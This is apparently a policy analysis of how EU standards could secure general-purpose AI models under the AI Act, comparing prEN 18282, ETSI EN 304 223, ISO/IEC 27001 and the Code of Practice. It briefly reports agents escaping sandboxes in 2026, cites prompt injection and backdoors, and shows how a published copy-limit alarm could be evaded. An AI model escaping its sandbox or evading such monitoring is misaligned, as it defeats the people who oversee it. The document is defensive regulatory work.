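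The European Commission could remove both obstacles by amending its request. It asks CEN and CENELEC to report promptly if they think the request's scope should change. But a second part of the standard, written under an amended request, would have to define its own attackers, assets and controls, so it would effectively be a separate standard.

Revising the standard's main text would be worse than adding a new part, because a start-up with a CV-screening tool would have to work out which requirements about data centres and foreign spies applied to it.

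### A separate standard under a new request

The AI Act already allows this route. Under Article 40(2), the Commission can request standards for the duties of model providers after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states, and other interested parties. The standards bodies may refuse a request.

The best argument for a separate standard is that its drafters could start from the duty in Article 55(1)(d). They could set the minimum level of attacker that providers must defend against, and cover algorithms and data sets as well as weights. They could also require protection against tampering after a model's weights become public, which is when the Code's security commitment ends. A provider that followed the finished standard would get the presumption of conformity that the Code can't give.

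The drafters could work from the Code and from ETSI EN 304 223, a standard from ETSI, the third official European standards organisation. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* describes the standard's 13 principles, which cover an AI system from design to end of life. The standard applies to models as well as systems, including generative AI, and combines established cybersecurity practices with measures against attacks such as data poisoning and indirect prompt injection.

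EN 304 223 has a more suitable scope than prEN 18282 as a starting point, because it covers both models and conventional security. But its requirements are a baseline for vendors, integrators and operators of all kinds. A baseline that a small software company can meet is unlikely to stop ten professional attackers with €1 million, let alone an intelligence service. A standard for systemic-risk models could borrow the structure of EN 304 223 but would need much stronger requirements for protecting weights and guarding against insiders.

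EN 304 223 doesn't give a presumption of conformity under the AI Act either, because the Commission addressed its request only to CEN and CENELEC. But those two bodies must take ETSI's work into account where appropriate, and Hallensleben lists ETSI among the organisations that work with the cybersecurity group.

The main objection to a separate standard is that it would fix requirements before anyone knows how well the Code works. The AI Office sent providers its first formal questions about security only in August 2026. Their answers might show that some of the Code's measures are impractical or that others are missing, and a standardisation request written before the answers arrive could repeat those flaws for years. This is a good reason to wait for the answers, but not indefinitely.

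### A package with a conventional security standard

Another option is to pair prEN 18282 with an existing standard for conventional security, most obviously ISO/IEC 27001, the best-known international standard for managing information security. A developer could use the draft to address poisoning, extraction and prompt injection, and ISO/IEC 27001 to address passwords, staff and buildings. This would require almost no new text, and many auditors already know how to check compliance with ISO/IEC 27001.

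The package would have trouble giving a presumption of conformity, though. Under the current request, a standard that ensures compliance only in combination with another must state this, and can't claim to cover what the other standard covers. A new request would probably contain the same rule. If it did, the Commission would have to accept the conventional standard for Article 55 on its own.

The Commission has already rejected a similar standard, ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI, for the AI Act's quality management duty, partly because the standard's concept of risk differs fundamentally from the Act's. The same objection would probably apply to ISO/IEC 27001, because it is mainly about risks to the organisation that uses it.

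The package also sets no minimum level of attacker that developers must prepare for. Two developers could follow both standards even if one prepared for opportunistic criminals and the other for a foreign state. The Code could supply that minimum, and the package would then be useful but not conclusive evidence for the AI Office.

### Staying with the Code

The Code already exists, specifies a minimum attacker to defend against and covers most of what the draft lacks. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the Code adequately covers Articles 53 and 55. It is also easier to change than a standard. Hallensleben notes that the AI Office decides on the Code, whereas national bodies from about 25 countries decide on a standard.

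That flexibility is also the main objection to relying on the Code permanently. The AI Office decides the text and then judges whether providers comply. A signatory that has carried out every measure still bears the burden of proof, whereas a cited standard would shift that burden to the office.

The difference is smaller than it looks because the Commission also decides whether to cite a standard. But it makes that decision once, publicly, for all companies, whereas it assesses each company's security under the Code separately and mostly in private.

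The Code would also still have gaps, such as its limited coverage of data poisoning by outsiders. The AI Office could fill this gap by referring to prEN 18282 in a later version of the Code. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu describes the Code as a bridge until harmonised standards for models exist, so using it permanently would depart from its original purpose.

### How long would each route take?

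The Code is already in force, and a provider could use the package as evidence as soon as prEN 18282 is final, whereas a new standard would take years.

The enquiry on prEN 18282 opened three years after the Commission's first request. If the Commission requested a standard for models in January 2027 and work progressed at the same speed, the enquiry would open in January 2030. Adoption and citation would take about another year at the pace of EN 18286, so the presumption of conformity would start around the end of 2030, in line with MLex's estimate.

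A faster schedule is possible. The formal project for prEN 18282 started 19 months before its enquiry, and a group that could build on the Code and a shared vocabulary might match that. The model standard could then be ready for citation in summer 2029. However, such schedules tend to slip. In September 2025, ETUC expected the cybersecurity draft to go to enquiry "shortly", but it took eight more months.

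ETSI's enquiry on EN 304 223 ran from 25 September to 24 November 2025, according to its *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models* (2025). ETSI has since published the standard. That was quick, but ETSI didn't have to satisfy a Commission request under the AI Act.

On 6 October 2026, the Commission proposed a general reform of European standard-setting. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* reports that the reform aims to cut the average development time from six years to four. The proposal includes binding deadlines, according to Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026). The European Parliament and the Council still have to approve it. Even if development took four years, work begun in January 2027 would not finish until 2031.

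The reform would also let companies use interim results to support conformity. That might help more than the shorter average, because companies could use a finished chapter on protecting weights while experts were still debating backdoors.

If standards fail, the Commission can write its own technical rules, known as common specifications. It told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any at that stage, but would reconsider if the finished standards for high-risk systems proved inadequate.

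### Who knows enough to write it?

Very few organisations have had to protect the weights of a frontier model. Only about ten companies received the AI Office's questions about security. Hallensleben counts roughly 200 experts in JTC 21 and more than 1,000 in the national committees, but most of them have probably never worked with such weights.

Outsiders can't easily check this. The committee's online platform shows only one affiliation for each expert, the national standards body that appointed them. A survey by the committee found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of its members. That answers part of Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint, but it doesn't show how many members understand the security of a large AI data centre.

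The companies with the most relevant experience would also have to follow the standard, so they have an incentive to write what they already do into it as good practice. But without their help, the drafters might require controls that don't work on thousands of linked processors.

The problem is less serious for the conventional part. Banks, cloud companies and armed forces have long experience protecting encryption keys, securing buildings and guarding against disloyal employees. CEN and CENELEC's cybersecurity committee, JTC 13, already works with the group that drafted prEN 18282. The main thing only AI developers know is how to apply these controls without making training and research too slow.

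European Commission grants could also help. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, they can pay for outside experts where a standards project lacks technical knowledge. Under the proposed reform, other standards organisations could contribute when a need is urgent or highly specialised, and protecting frontier models is arguably both. The Code has an advantage here because the AI Office can consult developers without giving them a vote.

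### How much can a public standard reveal?

Attackers could read a harmonised standard. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, because they are part of EU law. The Commission takes the ruling to apply once it has cited a standard in the Official Journal, while drafts can stay confidential. The proposed reform would make such standards freely available online.

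Most requirements could be public without much danger, because good security should work even if the attacker knows the general design. A thief gains little from learning that a company encrypts its weights and that two people must approve every use of the key.

Publishing exact settings in the standard would help thieves evade them. If the standard required an alarm whenever one account copied more than 20 gigabytes in an hour, a thief could copy 19 gigabytes an hour and have a two-terabyte model in about four and a half days. The public text should instead require the company to detect slow copying, set its own limits and test them against someone who doesn't know them.

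Barrett and colleagues recommend a similar division for developers' own documents. They consider it responsible to leave details such as security vulnerabilities out of public material, especially if auditors can see those details. The Code already divides information in much the same way, since its measures are public and the Model Report goes to the AI Office.

But this approach conflicts with another requirement on the Commission's checklist, that a standard be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. The more settings a standard leaves to confidential documents, the more it depends on each company's judgement. Someone outside the company then has to check those settings, so independent review would matter more in a model standard than in the Code, where a company with enough in-house expertise can probably avoid it.

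### Which controls are mature enough?

A harmonised standard has to reflect the "state of the art", so controls that are still experimental may not belong in it. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, warned that AI standards were immature compared with those in similar industries and that general-purpose AI posed its own challenges. JTC 21 has made progress since then, but many AI-specific defences are still immature.

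Most of the controls that prEN 18282 leaves out are mature. Companies have used access lists, encrypted storage, background checks and guarded buildings for decades. By contrast, adaptive attackers have beaten most published defences against prompt injection, and Barrett and colleagues warn that some backdoors may be impossible to remove. A standard for systemic-risk models could therefore set its firmest requirements on the subjects the draft omits.

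Some security measures are less established. Confidential computing and hardware limits on outgoing data serve conventional purposes, but using them across a large AI data centre is much newer. Sandboxes for capable agents are also unproven, as the escapes of 2026 showed. Experts disagree about what the strongest state-backed attackers can do, so nobody can yet describe established good practice for defending against them.

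A standard could partly avoid this problem by requiring a result and leaving the technique open. For example, the company might have to stop a red team that has the minimum attacker's resources, or notice it in time. Better techniques could then replace old ones without a new edition of the standard. But the Commission's checklist calls for reproducible tests, and two red teams will rarely try the same things. The standard could specify the team's resources, starting access and minimum list of attacks, which would make the tests comparable, though not identical.

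### What should come first?

The best option is probably to develop a separate standard in stages and keep the Code in force until the standard is ready. The first stage could cover custody of the weights, insider threats, physical security and independent review. The controls in these areas are mostly mature, and people outside the AI companies know them well. The standard could take its attack descriptions from prEN 18282 and add requirements on prompt injection and backdoors as defences against them improve.

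The current request expires at the end of February 2027, which would be a natural time for the Commission to decide whether to request a standard for systemic-risk models. It should rely heavily on the providers' answers to the AI Office. If most providers already protect their model weights about equally well, a standard would mainly add legal certainty, and the Commission could wait. If their protection varies widely, the Code leaves too much to each company's discretion, and the Commission should make its request soon because the standard would take at least two and a half years.
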